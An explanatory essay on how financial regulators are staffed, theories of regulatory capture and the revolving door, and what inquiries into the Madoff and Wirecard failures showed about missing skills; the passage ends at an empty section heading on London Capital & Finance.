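# Practitioners or lawyers: how regulators are staffed, what they catch, and the risk of capture

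## Who works for regulators and what capture means

A regulator is a public body that writes rules for the firms in an industry, checks whether they follow them and acts against those that do not. Banks, airlines, oil drillers and stock markets all have regulators, and since 2023 several governments have also set up institutes to test the most capable AI models. Regulators can hire people who have worked in the industry, who know how its firms run but may still have friends in them. Lawyers who move between subjects lack these ties, but they may miss trouble that an insider would spot. Accountants, statisticians and other technical specialists can check a firm's figures without having worked in the industry. Most regulators employ a mixture, so people usually argue about the proportions and who gets which job.

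That argument depends on three questions: which staff notice when a firm is failing or breaking the rules, whether staff who came from the industry treat it more gently than others would, and what someone must know to judge a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). Most of the evidence on the first two comes from finance, where regulators have left decades of records about their staff and decisions. Government testing of AI models is only a few years old.

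### How a regulator divides its work

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the main regulator of American markets in shares, bonds and investment funds. It oversees more than 30,000 entities, including about 15,900 investment advisers and 13,500 funds, according to *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), a staffing review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

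A new rule usually starts in the division that handles the subject, such as Investment Management for funds. Lawyers do most of the drafting because the rule has to fit the statutes and survive a challenge in court. Economists estimate its effects, and the commissioners who lead the agency give final approval.

Regulators also examine firms, inspecting them or their filings before any legal case exists. Non-lawyers do most of this work. In a recruitment brochure from 2013 or earlier, the SEC described the staff who examine firms from its regional offices as mainly accountants and examiners. At headquarters, accountants and lawyers both review the documents that companies publish for investors.

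Regulators also enforce the rules by investigating breaches and bringing cases. Lawyers usually lead enforcement, with accountants and economists in support. The table gives the size of the divisions that do most of this work, and the share of each that left in the year to September 2025, when the SEC offered staff incentives to leave.

| Division or office | Main work | Staff, October 2024 | Left in fiscal 2025 |
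|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Investigates possible breaches, recommends cases | 1,305 | 18% |
| Examinations | Inspects advisers, funds, brokers and exchanges | 1,079 | 14% |
| Corporation Finance | Reviews companies' disclosures | 429 | 14% |
| Trading and Markets | Oversees exchanges, brokers and clearing agencies | 276 | 22% |
| Investment Management | Develops policy on funds and advisers, reviews their filings | 219 | 24% |
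| Economic and Risk Analysis | Supplies economic and data analysis to the rest | 191 | 12% |
| Chief Accountant | Advises on accounting and auditing | 43 | 23% |

Few of the SEC's staff write rules. Gensler (2024), then the agency's chair, testified that the vast majority worked on day-to-day market oversight and answering questions from the public and firms. Even before the 2025 departures, there were about thirty registered entities for every person in the Division of Examinations. Much therefore depends on which firms, and which of their documents, examiners choose to review.

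Lawyers have long been the SEC's largest profession. Financial Planning's *SEC Factoids* put them at 44% of its 3,208 employees in September 2003, compared with 22% for accountants and financial analysts and 6% for investigators and examiners. The brochure gives a similar proportion, 1,500 lawyers among about 3,500 staff. Lawyers and accountants tend to do different jobs, so a raw count of what each group discovers would mostly reflect their assignments. A fair comparison needs lawyers and accountants doing the same task.

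### Four kinds of knowledge

People who argue about staffing often use the word "expertise" for four things that employees pick up in different places.

A practitioner is a regulator's employee who has worked in the industry, either at a regulated firm or at a firm that serves it directly, as audit firms serve listed companies. A technical specialist is trained in a technique such as accounting, statistics or machine learning, and may or may not have worked in the industry. Supervisory experience is the skill that comes from examining many firms as a regulator and learning how what firms say about themselves tends to differ from their records. Legal skill is knowing what the rules require, what counts as proof and how to build a case. A legal generalist is an employee trained in law who works across subjects and has not worked in the industry.

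Suppose an investment fund holds bonds that almost never trade, so its managers set the prices themselves. A former bond trader sees that nobody would pay the listed price for one of them, though she could not name the rule the fund has broken. A statistician just out of university, who has never met a trader, notices that the prices move too smoothly from month to month. An examiner who came from an unrelated job but has since inspected fifty funds asks for the minutes of the meetings where the prices were set, because he has seen what missing minutes mean. The lawyer could not price a bond or analyze the data, but she can tell the others what duty the managers owed their investors and which emails would persuade a judge.

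One person can have several of these kinds of knowledge, but such people are scarcer than a large headcount suggests. GAO reports that in staff reviews after the 2025 departures, SEC officials noted that few employees knew both rulemaking and cryptocurrency, although the agency's new chairman might want rules on cryptocurrency. The Division of Investment Management found that it had lost expertise in rulemaking and in the 1940 statute that governs investment funds. Employees with 20 years or more at the agency were disproportionately likely to take the buyouts, and 33 of the 61 staff whom GAO interviewed said that departing colleagues had taken unique knowledge or specialist expertise with them. Those 61 are not a representative sample and were describing colleagues, so the figure is better evidence of staff concern than of how much expertise was lost. The knowledge they described was largely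 built up inside the regulator, and hiring from Wall Street would not directly replace it.

Supervisory experience is easy to overlook because it comes with no credential. *The Liberal Tilt of Financial Regulators*, a study of the politics of SEC attorneys between 1996 and 2023, puts the average attorney's stay at 12 years. That is long enough for someone who arrived with only a law degree to learn a lot about how firms behave, although an attorney who spends those years in court will learn less about this than one who joins inspections. The SEC's budget document for fiscal 2017 listed hiring more industry experts, better data analysis and more training as separate reasons for improvements in its examination programme. The SEC had reason to report improvement because it was asking for money, and the document does not show how much each measure contributed.

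### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Before the term existed, Richard Olney, a prominent American lawyer, assured a railroad president in 1892 that the commission overseeing the railroads would be useful to them, because such a body grows more inclined to the railroads' view as it ages. In 1955 the political scientist Marver Bernstein gave a general account in which an agency starts out energetic, loses its supporters, and ends up treating the industry's interests as its own. Economists took up the idea after 1971, when George Stigler argued that regulation ultimately works for the industry's benefit.

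Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, sets out several competing definitions of capture, and what a critic has to prove depends on which one is used. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, two Harvard scholars, require that regulation turn away from the public interest and toward the industry's, that it do so consistently or repeatedly, and that this result at least partly from the industry's own intent and action. A single lenient decision would not qualify, and neither would a regulator that went wrong with no help from industry. Reiss, a law professor, looks for intentional influence and drops the public interest test, because almost any policy can plausibly be defended as meeting it when the decision is made. Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite, in a study of Australian nursing-home regulation, split capture into sympathy with the industry's problems, identification with the industry, and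 a lack of toughness in enforcement, any of which an inspector can show without the others. They found only limited evidence that ties to the industry went with capture, and the effects they did find were weak.

A case from American banking shows how hard the stricter definition is to apply. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over the late fees on her credit card. While the case was under way, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main regulator of national banks, proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. The rule made Citibank's late fees subject only to the law of South Dakota, where the bank had placed its card business because the state's rules suited it. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, presents this as an apparent case of capture but notes that freeing banks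 from fifty different sets of fee limits might lower the cost of credit, and that the agency might simply have read the statute that way. He is similarly cautious about the loosening of financial rules before the crisis that began in 2007, because a bad outcome does not prove that a decision was bad when officials made it, although he doubts that the crisis was a fluke.

Closeness between a regulator and its industry is even weaker evidence of capture, because it can also make regulation work better. Since 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let airlines and their staff report safety problems in return for a waiver of penalties. By one count it has received roughly 900,000 reports, which contain information it could not get otherwise, though Reiss admits she cannot show that they helped cause the fall in fatal accidents. She also describes a case at Southwest Airlines, where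 an FAA inspector apparently warned of fatigue cracks in aircraft as early as 2003. Nobody acted, because the FAA's principal maintenance inspector was on such good terms with the airline's senior managers. FAA staff even told the airline about inspections in advance. An official could publicly defend the reporting scheme as a way to get airlines to confide in the agency, but could not defend the tip-offs.

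### Cultural capture

Besides the obvious routes of bribes and job offers, regulators can be captured through shared outlook, status and social ties, which is called cultural capture. According to Kwak, a law professor, regulators lean toward positions that come from people they see as members of their own group, people they see as higher in status, and people in their social networks. He imagines an agency employee meeting a lawyer for a Wall Street bank. They went to the same law school, she earns several times his salary, and their children may be classmates. Each of these facts can make her argument sound a little better to him than it is.

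The employee in this example could be someone who has never worked at a bank. Hiring lawyers instead of bankers therefore removes only one source of sympathy with the industry.

Kwak supports the mechanisms with laboratory and field experiments. Trainee officers in the Swiss army, randomly assigned to platoons, trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others. In another experiment, players whom the researchers had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz received better offers in a bargaining game, although the labels were effectively random. These results show that arbitrary groupings and status change how people treat each other. However, the experiments involved small stakes and no regulators, so they offer limited evidence about decisions such as those on a bank's capital. For the regulatory setting, Kwak relies on observation, such as an incident in 2010 during a visit by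 the team setting up a new consumer finance agency. A bank executive mistook someone there for a member of the team. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the bank's existing regulator, which kept staff on the premises.

Kwak does not claim to have proved that cultural capture decides outcomes. In a later blog post, *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he concedes that regulatory decisions always have more than one sufficient explanation, and that data on matters such as whose children share a school are hard to find. He argues for taking the idea seriously anyway because rules against bribery do nothing about influence that involves no money. A government that guards only against self-interest therefore leaves that influence unchecked without having decided to.

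### The revolving door and cooling-off periods

The revolving door is the movement of people between a regulator and the firms it oversees, in either direction. Zheng notes in *The Revolving Door* that Mary Jo White became chair of the SEC after a decade at a law firm defending Wall Street banks and executives, while Mary Schapiro, an earlier chair, left for a consulting firm that drew nearly a third of its senior executives from financial regulators. White's career also shows that lawyers and industry people can't be neatly separated, since she was a lawyer whose clients were the industry.

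Staff hired from a bank may bring its assumptions as well as knowledge the agency lacks. Those who hope to leave for a bank may avoid offending it, or may try to impress it by being tough, and economic theorists disagree about which incentive is stronger. Kwak argues that this traffic also affects staff who never move, because when so many colleagues cross over, regulators and the industry's representatives come to look like the same people at different points in their careers. From 2009 to mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists.

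How often people move between government and business depends on which jobs are counted. Asaf Eckstein, Ziv Granov and Ariel Shillo reported on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in October 2025 that 495 of the 6,430 directors and executive officers of S&P 500 companies, or 7.7%, had worked in government. Of those 495, 83 came from the military, 65 from the Federal Reserve and only 13 from the SEC, and only 128 had moved within the same sector. The count covers only people who reached the top of very large companies, so it leaves out mid-ranking examiners who join regional banks or compliance consultancies.

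A cooling-off period is a time during which a person who has moved between a regulator and the private sector may not deal with their former employer or agency. It can apply to people joining an agency, as when a new examiner must stay off a previous employer's accounts, or to people leaving one. Eckstein and his co-authors use the phrase differently, for the gap they observed between a person's government job and their corporate one, which was under two years for more than a third of their group. A long gap may mean that a rule held the person back, or only that they spent some years elsewhere first.

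### What studies can measure

Researchers cannot observe knowledge or loyalty directly, so they use proxies from personnel records and public career histories, such as a law degree, an accounting licence or the name of a past employer. These proxies are narrow, and some mix kinds of knowledge that the debate needs to separate. In the United States, an accounting licence normally requires a period of supervised work, which many accountants complete at an audit firm, so the licence can indicate both technical training and industry experience. A law degree does not show whether its holder has spent ten years on securities or has just moved from fisheries policy. A bank's name on a CV does not show whether the person was a trader or a recruiter. If a study finds that licensed accountants catch more errors in company accounts than lawyers do, that result does not show whether a former banker would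 do better than either, or whether an accountant would have caught the mispriced bonds.

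## What theory predicts when regulators hire from industry

Most economic models of the revolving door are about officials who hope to leave for industry rather than people hired from it. They are still relevant to hiring from industry, because someone who has worked at a bank can usually get a job at one more easily than a lawyer who hasn't. Depending on the model, the prospect of such a job may corrupt officials, give them a reason to learn, or hardly matter.

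### How an industry wins political support

Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) starts from the state's power to coerce. An industry can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products or fix prices. It usually prefers protection to cash, because new firms would enter to share the cash. By Stigler's figures, oil import quotas cost American consumers $5 billion a year but were worth only as much to the industry as $2.5 billion in cash.

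Consumers far outnumber oil refiners, but each consumer loses only a little from oil quotas, votes rarely and has to vote on every subject at once, so few bother to study the quotas. Each refiner has a great deal at stake. The industry can offer politicians votes and money, and a politician who refuses ten large industries will face an opponent backed by all ten.

Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that 48 American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from railroads. States allowed heavier trucks where farms had more trucks, where railroads mostly carried freight over distances too long for trucks to compete, and where roads were better. These factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheeled trucks but only a quarter for six-wheeled ones. A second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers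 and nurses, gave results that Stigler called not robust.

If Stigler is right, it matters little who works at the agency. He compared criticising the railroad commission for favouring railroads to criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries, since only a change in the commission's political support would change its behaviour. Later writers think he went too far. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) credits him with opening up the political analysis of regulation, but not with settling it. Another ProMarket contributor argues that rules depend heavily on whether regulators believe the rules will do good, and therefore on whose information regulators trust. Staffing would then matter a lot, because a former banker and a career lawyer are likely to trust different people.

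### Paying an official to keep quiet

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole 1988, journal version 1991) looks at the agency itself. In the model, Congress pays a monopoly, such as an electricity company, and only the company knows whether its costs are low or high. Congress has to pay enough to keep a high-cost company running, so a low-cost one can pose as high-cost and keep the difference. Congress therefore employs an agency to investigate. Sometimes the agency finds proof of the true costs, and sometimes it finds nothing. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide it by claiming to have found nothing.

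The company will reward the official for that silence, though not necessarily in cash. Laffont and Tirole list later jobs with the company or its law firm, personal friendships, and an industry's agreement not to criticise the agency in public. Such favours cost the company more than they are worth to the official, which helps the public by limiting what the company can offer. Suppose silence is worth $10 million to the company, and it has to spend $2 to give the official $1 of benefit. The most it can offer is worth $5 million to him, so Congress can keep him honest by paying $5 million for proof. If the company finds a cheaper way to reward him, Congress has to pay more.

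Congress can also reduce what the company gains from the regulator's silence by moving closer to reimbursing its costs. This leaves less profit for a low-cost company that poses as high-cost, but a company that gets its costs back has less reason to cut them. The threat of capture therefore costs the public money even if nobody takes a favour.

Laffont and Tirole assume that the agency's budget determines an official's chance of finding proof. Hiring practitioners could raise that chance, but it could also make officials cheaper for a company to reward, because the company has a use for them and knows how to reach them. The model does not show which effect is larger.

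### When some collusion may be worth tolerating

*Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (Che, 1995) argues that the prospect of an industry job can make an official a better regulator, because it gives her a reason to learn how the industry operates. She may also regulate more aggressively to show firms how able she is. Even the prospect of a corrupt deal can help, because an official who wants to sell her silence must first find something the firm wants hidden. Some of those deals will fail, and the government then learns what she found.

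An invented example, much simpler than Che's model, shows the trade-off. Of 100 firms, 20 are hiding a serious breach. An official who relies on routine checks finds 8 of them. She would find 16 if she spent her evenings learning how the industry keeps its books, but her salary is the same either way, so she doesn't. The prospect of an industry job gives her a reason to learn. She then finds 16, hides 3 to please possible employers and reports 13, so the public does better than when she found 8 and reported them all. The public would be no better off if she hid 8, and worse off if she hid more.

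If the agency could train its staff to find 14 breaches without the prospect of an outside job, the public would be worse off whenever she hid more than 2 of the 16 she finds. Tolerance therefore makes the least sense for an agency that can build skill itself. The example also counts every breach equally, although firms would pay most to hide the worst ones.

Salant (1995), in *Behind the Revolving Door*, finds a different benefit. Firms invest little when their managers and regulators leave office at the same time. Staggered terms and the prospect of later industry jobs for regulators can increase investment, because each side then has reason to respond to how the other has behaved.

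### Capture over time

A firm cannot sign a contract that promises an official a job in return for leniency, so the official has to trust the firm. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain that he might do so because hiring is public, and today's officials can see that a lenient predecessor got a good job. A firm gains nothing by paying a promised bribe, because bribes are secret and later officials never learn whether it paid. Job offers also need no explicit agreement, which leaves prosecutors without evidence.

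A firm's promise of a job in return for silence is believable only if the firm deals with the agency often and cares about future profits. When the promise isn't believable, De Chiara and Schwarz would leave the revolving door open. When capture is a danger, they compare several policies, including a conditional ban, which lets an official take an industry job only after reporting something unfavourable to the firm, so that nobody can earn a job by staying silent.

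In the paper's illustrative figures, a firm gains 20 from approval of a product, half of all products are unsafe, and an unsafe one causes 30 of harm. The official always discovers the danger and can hide it one time in five, at a cost to himself of 0.5. When he later joins the firm, he adds to its profits. The table applies the paper's formulas with that contribution set at 1 and at 4, for a firm that values next period's profit at 90% of this period's. Each entry is the average benefit to society per period.

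| Policy | Official adds 1 | Official adds 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything, with no regulator | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Open door, tolerate capture | 9.95 | 12.95 |
| Ban every official from industry jobs | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Conditional ban | 10.50 | 12.00 |
| Open door, bonus for reporting danger (each dollar costs society an extra $1) | 9.84 | 12.84 |
| The same bonus (each dollar costs society an extra $0.30) | 10.65 | 13.65 |

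The conditional ban is always better than the complete ban, because it lets half of the officials take their knowledge to industry. But when that knowledge is valuable enough, tolerating capture is better than either ban. An unsafe product then gets through in one period out of ten, for an average loss of 1.05, while the conditional ban wastes 2.

Bonuses work best when raising public money costs little. Laffont and Tirole roughly estimate that raising a dollar of public money in the United States costs the economy an extra 30 cents. But De Chiara and Schwarz acknowledge that many agencies cannot pay civil servants by results, and that voters may resent such pay.

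The conditional ban works only if reports are clearly favourable or unfavourable, as with a patent or a drug approval. A bank examiner's letter, by contrast, may praise the lending and criticise the board. The ban may also lead a firm to neglect safety to improve its chance of hiring the official. The United States already has a temporary version for procurement officials, who cannot immediately accept pay from a contractor after awarding it a contract above a set value.

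### Lenient to win a job, or tough to earn one

Under the rent-seeking hypothesis, officials go easy on firms to win jobs with them. Brezis and Weiss (1997) call a later job that pays more than the official could otherwise earn an implicit bribe. Under the human-capital hypothesis, officials are tough to show skills that firms and their lawyers will pay for. Zheng adds that officials may also bring more cases, or write vague and complicated rules that firms need help to follow, to enlarge the market for services they will later sell.

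A lot of evidence fits both main hypotheses. For example, *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* reports that financial firms' share prices rose on average when they hired former regulators between 2001 and 2015, but a firm could gain either from the person's skill or from favours.

To tell rent-seeking from human capital, a researcher would compare an official's decisions about a future employer with his decisions about other firms, and with colleagues' decisions about that employer. If the rent-seeking explanation is right, the official should be softest on the firm that later hires him, but less so in a recession, when firms have few jobs to offer. If the human capital explanation is right, he should do good work on every firm, including his future employer, and the toughest officials should get the best offers. The researcher also needs later evidence of whether each decision was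 right, such as an accident or a restatement (a company's formal correction of its published accounts). Without it, the researcher can't tell whether an official who finds little wrong is lenient or just has honest firms to inspect.

Harshness alone would not confirm the human-capital hypothesis, since Zheng's motive also produces it. The type of case would help tell the two apart, because difficult cases that hold up show skill, while many routine cases mainly create work for advisers. Researchers have made some of these comparisons for patent examiners and SEC lawyers, with mixed results.

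### Depending on industry for information

None of these models requires the official to have worked in industry. The argument for hiring practitioners rests more on the knowledge an agency would otherwise lack. The political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that as an industry becomes more complex, regulators find it harder to get expertise from outside it. They then depend on firms to explain what a rule would do, and policy moves toward what the firms want, even if no one offers regulators a bribe or a job.

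Hübert, Rezaee and Colner (2021), in *Going Into Government*, model someone entering government from an interest group. In their model, government and the group disagree about a policy's aims, but both want it to be well made. A government without expertise has to let the group help write the policy, and the group wants concessions in return. If the government hires an expert from the group, it can do more of the work itself and concede less. The expert may take the job even though she shares the group's aims, provided she adds enough to the government's ability.

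The motivating case is healthcare.gov, the American health insurance website that crashed at its launch in 2013. Only 1% of the 3.7 million people who tried to register in the first week succeeded. To fix it, President Obama turned to his chief technology officer, Todd Park, who had come from the technology industry.

Hübert and colleagues assume that the newcomer cannot change what the government wants. Kwak's account of cultural capture suggests that she can, because colleagues who admire her career may come to share her view of which risks matter. The two effects can occur together, so an agency could become better at writing rules but less inclined to write strict ones. The agency's reason for hiring her also matters. Katic argues in *Antecedents and Consequences of the Revolving Door* that agencies may recruit from industry to build support for their initiatives. An agency with that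 aim would look for people the industry respects, who may not be those who know most about the industry's weaknesses.

### The case for legal generalists

One argument for hiring legal generalists is that an agency may lose in court even when it is right about a firm. A lawyer who plans for a trial from the first day can preserve evidence that others would overlook. Fair procedure protects firms from hostile or mistaken officials. It also makes favours harder to grant, since officials must give written reasons and treat similar firms alike. De Chiara and Schwarz rely on fair procedure too, because rewarding damaging reports is safe only if the evidence can survive review.

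A lawyer can also question witnesses and check their accounts against documents in banking or in fisheries, so an agency can move her to wherever trouble appears. She may notice when one industry treats as normal a practice that would alarm regulators in another. She is also less exposed to conflicts of interest, because she has no former colleagues in the industry to embarrass or old employer there to return to.

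De Chiara and Schwarz provide some formal support for this. They find that capture is harder to sustain when an official would be worth more in another job than at the regulated firm, because the firm has to overpay for someone it does not need. They also find that a government may sometimes prefer less able officials, who find less and so give the firm less reason to buy their silence.

The courtroom argument is convincing for enforcement, but a lawyer can prove only what somebody has noticed. Some failures break no rule, as when a bank lends recklessly within the law. Fair procedure does not require every examiner to be a lawyer, since lawyers can review practitioners' decisions and keep them from overseeing their former employers. Fair procedure also costs money. Stigler cites a study in which natural gas sold between American states cost 5 to 6% more than gas sold within a state, because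 of the cost and delay of federal review.

Moving between subjects also has a drawback. A lawyer new to derivatives has to ask somebody to explain them, and the people who know most usually work for the banks. Reiss adds that firms have more reason to share information with a friendly regulator, so a newcomer who keeps her distance may learn even less. After ten years in derivatives she may need less help from the industry, but by then she is no longer a generalist.

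Generalists who owe the industry nothing when they are hired may still look to it for later work. Stigler suggested that so many politicians are lawyers because everyone employs lawyers. An industry can therefore reward a lawyer-politician by sending work to his law firm, whereas it would have to bribe a politician who was a doctor. Laffont and Tirole also count the regulated firm's lawyers among an official's possible employers. An agency that hires only lawyers may therefore replace a revolving door to banks with one to the banks' law firms.

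The finding about less able officials also holds only when weaker staff make capture not worthwhile for the firm or make bonuses cheaper. If the government uses a conditional ban or tolerates capture, De Chiara and Schwarz always favour the abler official. They also define a less able official only as someone who misses more dangers, which doesn't describe a good lawyer well.

The theories conflict most directly over expertise. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, an official who knows less can be harder to capture because he has less to hide. McCarty, like Hübert and colleagues, argues that a government that knows less is easier to influence because it needs the industry's help. Both can be right, since hiding a known danger and never finding it are different failures. Che's argument also conflicts with the case for long cooling-off periods, which remove a reason for officials to be lenient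 but may also remove a reason for them to learn. Stigler's theory implies that agencies under the same political pressure will behave alike whoever works there. Evidence from past failures can help test these claims, especially if it shows whether anyone at the agency noticed the problem and what they did about it.

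## Inquiries into failures that regulators missed

After a large fraud or a bank collapse, governments often appoint someone to find out why the regulator did not stop it. Investigators can read staff emails and question those involved, so they can often tell whether anyone at the regulator had noticed the problem. If nobody understood the warning signs, different staff might have helped, but better-qualified people might have done no better if the existing staff understood the signs and held back or lacked the legal power to go further.

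### Madoff and the check nobody made

Bernard Madoff ran a well-known share-dealing firm in New York and also managed money for funds and wealthy clients. The money management business was a Ponzi scheme in which he paid withdrawals out of other clients' deposits and made up the trades on clients' statements. After he confessed in December 2008, the SEC's Inspector General, David Kotz, searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people. Kotz (2009), in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, told a Senate committee that the SEC had received six substantive complaints since 1992, and that its staff had carried out three examinations and two investigations of the investment business without finding the fraud.

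Some of the complaints rested on knowledge of the market. Madoff said that he limited his clients' losses with options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price. Every option needs someone to take the other side. Employees of one investment firm worked out from public information that too few options traded on the exchange for his account to be true, and that he could not have found enough partners for private deals. SEC examiners came across their emails in April 2004. In 2005 the agency received a complaint titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", which listed about 30 warning signs. People in the industry had already explained the problem, so the SEC needed staff who could follow and test the explanation rather than its own options trader to discover it.

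Two SEC offices examined Madoff separately, and one learned about the other's work from Madoff himself. FTI, a consulting firm, reassessed both examinations in the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009). The Washington team, which came from a group that oversaw markets and brokers, looked for front-running, in which a broker trades for its own benefit just ahead of a customer's large order. A separate tip had suggested front-running, and managers said it was also the group's area of expertise. A hedge fund manager had complained to the office months earlier without mentioning front-running. He had asked whether the market was big enough for Madoff's trades and why no independent firm held the assets.

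The SEC had other examiners who specialised in investment advisers. Managers acknowledged that these examiners would have known to verify the returns and check who held the assets, but nobody asked them to help.

The New York team started eight months after the emails came to light, partly because managers were waiting for an examiner they believed knew options well. One team member wrote a note asking who was on the other side of the options contracts. Madoff then said he had stopped using options, and the team dropped the matter, although its own file contained evidence that he had not.

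The third attempt, an enforcement investigation that began in 2006, followed the most detailed complaint. Kotz found that the staff were relatively inexperienced and did not grasp the complaint's analysis. They spent most of their time on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether the funds that invested with him had disclosed enough to their own clients. A lawyer can answer both questions without knowing whether any trades took place.

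In each attempt, staff came close to asking an outsider for the trading records.

| Attempt | What staff did | What they left undone |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 examination | Got records of the central share depository from Madoff | Asking the depository itself |
| 2004 examination, Washington | Drafted a request for trading data to the brokers' self-regulatory body | Sending it, because the data would take too long to review |
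| 2005 examination, New York | Asked Barclays about Madoff's trades and learned of no recent activity | Contacting the British affiliate that Barclays named in its reply |
| 2006 investigation | Learned that Madoff had no options positions on a given date | Following up |
| 2006 investigation | Drafted a letter to his supposed European trading partners | Sending it |

FTI's consultants later made the check themselves. Madoff's statements to a single client fund showed 35,682,300 shares in 14 large companies on 26 January 2005, but the depository's records showed his firm holding 90,200 shares in those companies, most of them probably for its ordinary share-dealing business. The consultants could not check his options in the same way because they lacked complete data, and they thought his claimed holdings of government debt would have been harder to disprove. The share records alone would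 have shown that something was wrong, but no outside investor could have obtained them without legal authority.

The staff therefore mainly lacked supervisory experience, specifically the habit of checking a firm's word with a third party, along with technical knowledge of how trades settle. They may also have known too little about the law. The New York examiners wanted to visit the funds that invested with Madoff, but their supervisor refused, apparently in part because he feared a lawsuit if the funds then withdrew their money. FTI recommended training on what personal liability examiners face, if any. It also recommended that examiners verify a sample of trades with an outside party whenever someone alleges fraud, and that half of the examination staff hold a relevant professional certificate within three years.

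### Can an inquiry blame any background?

Kotz's main report, the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*, described one team as made up entirely of attorneys with little experience of trading shares or options. Varma objects to this line of criticism in a September 2009 blog post, *The SEC Madoff Investigation Report*. He counted 25 uses of "inexperienced" or "lack of experience" in Kotz's report, and says Kotz faulted good attorneys for lacking trading experience and investigators who had traded for lacking investigative experience.

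Both criticisms can be fair if they are about a team. Exposing a trading fraud takes someone who can see that the trades are implausible and someone who knows how to prove it, and a team can lack either. But the objection is still reasonable, because almost any team lacks some skill, and an investigator can always blame a failure on the missing one. To prove that the missing skill caused the failure, the investigator would have to show that similar teams with that skill did better. The managers' remark about the investment adviser specialists comes closest to such evidence, but they made it after the fraud was public.

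Varma still attributes the failure to incompetence, but he writes that Kotz documented it so eagerly that a reader might wonder whether Kotz was covering up something worse. Varma argues that staff knew Madoff was lying to them, but that their seniors seemed unwilling to let them follow the facts, and that Madoff's standing in the industry and at the SEC seems to have intimidated the staff. Kotz had investigated the relationship between an SEC official and Madoff's niece, whom the official later married, and found that it had not influenced the examinations. He also found no sign that senior officials had interfered.

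Emails and testimony are good evidence about interference and bribes, but weaker evidence about deference, which leaves few traces. An examiner who accepts an implausible answer because a famous man gave it may sincerely remember finding it plausible. Cultural capture, as Kwak describes it, could explain this, but so could inexperience. The supervisor's refusal to let examiners contact the funds is consistent with the intimidation Varma describes. Intimidation fits the Washington team's unsent letter less well, since the staff gave workload as their reason, and managers soon moved them to another project and never sent them back.

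### Wirecard and the two-stage system

Germany's failure to stop Wirecard is harder to blame on untrained staff. Wirecard was a payments company in the DAX 30, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. In June 2020 it announced that €1.9 billion it claimed to hold in escrow accounts was missing, and filed for insolvency within days. The European Commission then asked the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, to examine how German officials had supervised the company's financial reporting.

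The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a private organisation that the German government had recognised since 2005, examined companies' accounts first. BaFin, the state financial regulator, could ask FREP to examine a particular company, but could take over only if it had substantial doubts about FREP's work or conclusions.

ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) rated the staff of BaFin and FREP as highly skilled and experienced in accounting, and found that both bodies had put enough people on the case. FREP had examined Wirecard's accounts for 2014 and found no error. Whistle-blowers and journalists raised allegations during that examination, and the reviewers thought that FREP should have followed them up more thoroughly and with more scepticism. FREP then did not examine the accounts for 2015, 2016 and 2017, although the press was reporting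 specific doubts about the company. BaFin requested an examination of the half-year accounts for 2018, but until October 2019 neither body extended it to the revenue that Wirecard claimed to earn through partner companies. The press had questioned early that year whether the revenue existed.

BaFin's critics called its approach legalistic because officials asked whether a matter fell within their duties before asking whether Wirecard's money existed. ESMA's findings partly support this. BaFin and FREP disagreed about who should do what when there were signs of fraud. Both had to notify prosecutors of suspected crimes, but both thought the law set a high threshold for doing so. BaFin notified prosecutors on 18 June 2020, after Wirecard's auditor told it that someone had falsified the bank confirmations.

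Some of the obstacles were real, however. Neither body had the power to conduct forensic examinations, and the reviewers doubted that either could demand enough information to turn a suspicion into something a prosecutor could use. Confidentiality rules limited what FREP could tell BaFin, and what the body overseeing auditors could tell either of them. The reviewers did not assess whether BaFin and FREP had read German law correctly, so it is unclear whether parliament needed to change the law or the lawyers were too cautious, which hiring more accountants would not have fixed.

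Other failings were in how BaFin gathered and shared information, not in skill or law. Its accounting team had not seen some of the relevant press articles, even when Wirecard's share price had dropped sharply after publication. Another team once did not pass on a complaint that should have raised doubts about the accounts, because it thought the complaint mattered only to teams other than accounting.

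ESMA's review covered only the supervision of accounts. Giegold (2020), then a German member of the European Parliament, noted in *ESMA report on Wirecard reveals deficits at BaFin* that such reviews have a narrow framework. The review left out BaFin's most criticised decisions. In February 2019 BaFin banned new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months, and it later filed a criminal complaint against Financial Times journalists who had reported the allegations. A shortage of accountants can't explain why BaFin was so ready to treat critics as suspects.

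ESMA looked for signs of outside influence. BaFin sent the finance ministry at least 17 reports on Wirecard between 2016 and 2020, some of them before BaFin acted. The reviewers saw no evidence that the ministry had steered BaFin, but they did not have a full record of telephone calls. They also found that some of the BaFin staff who monitored market abuse had traded in securities related to Wirecard. Separately from this case, they objected to FREP's leaders holding seats on company boards.

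Germany ended FREP's role at the end of 2021 and gave BaFin sole responsibility for enforcing accounting rules, with stronger powers. BaFin also hired auditors and forensic specialists. These hires are consistent with ESMA's high rating of the earlier staff, because checking whether accounts follow the reporting standards is different from checking whether the bank balances behind them exist. Forensic skill was missing in this case. Because the new powers and the new staff arrived at about the same time, it would be hard to credit any later improvement to the hiring alone.

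### London Capital & Finance and the unread accounts

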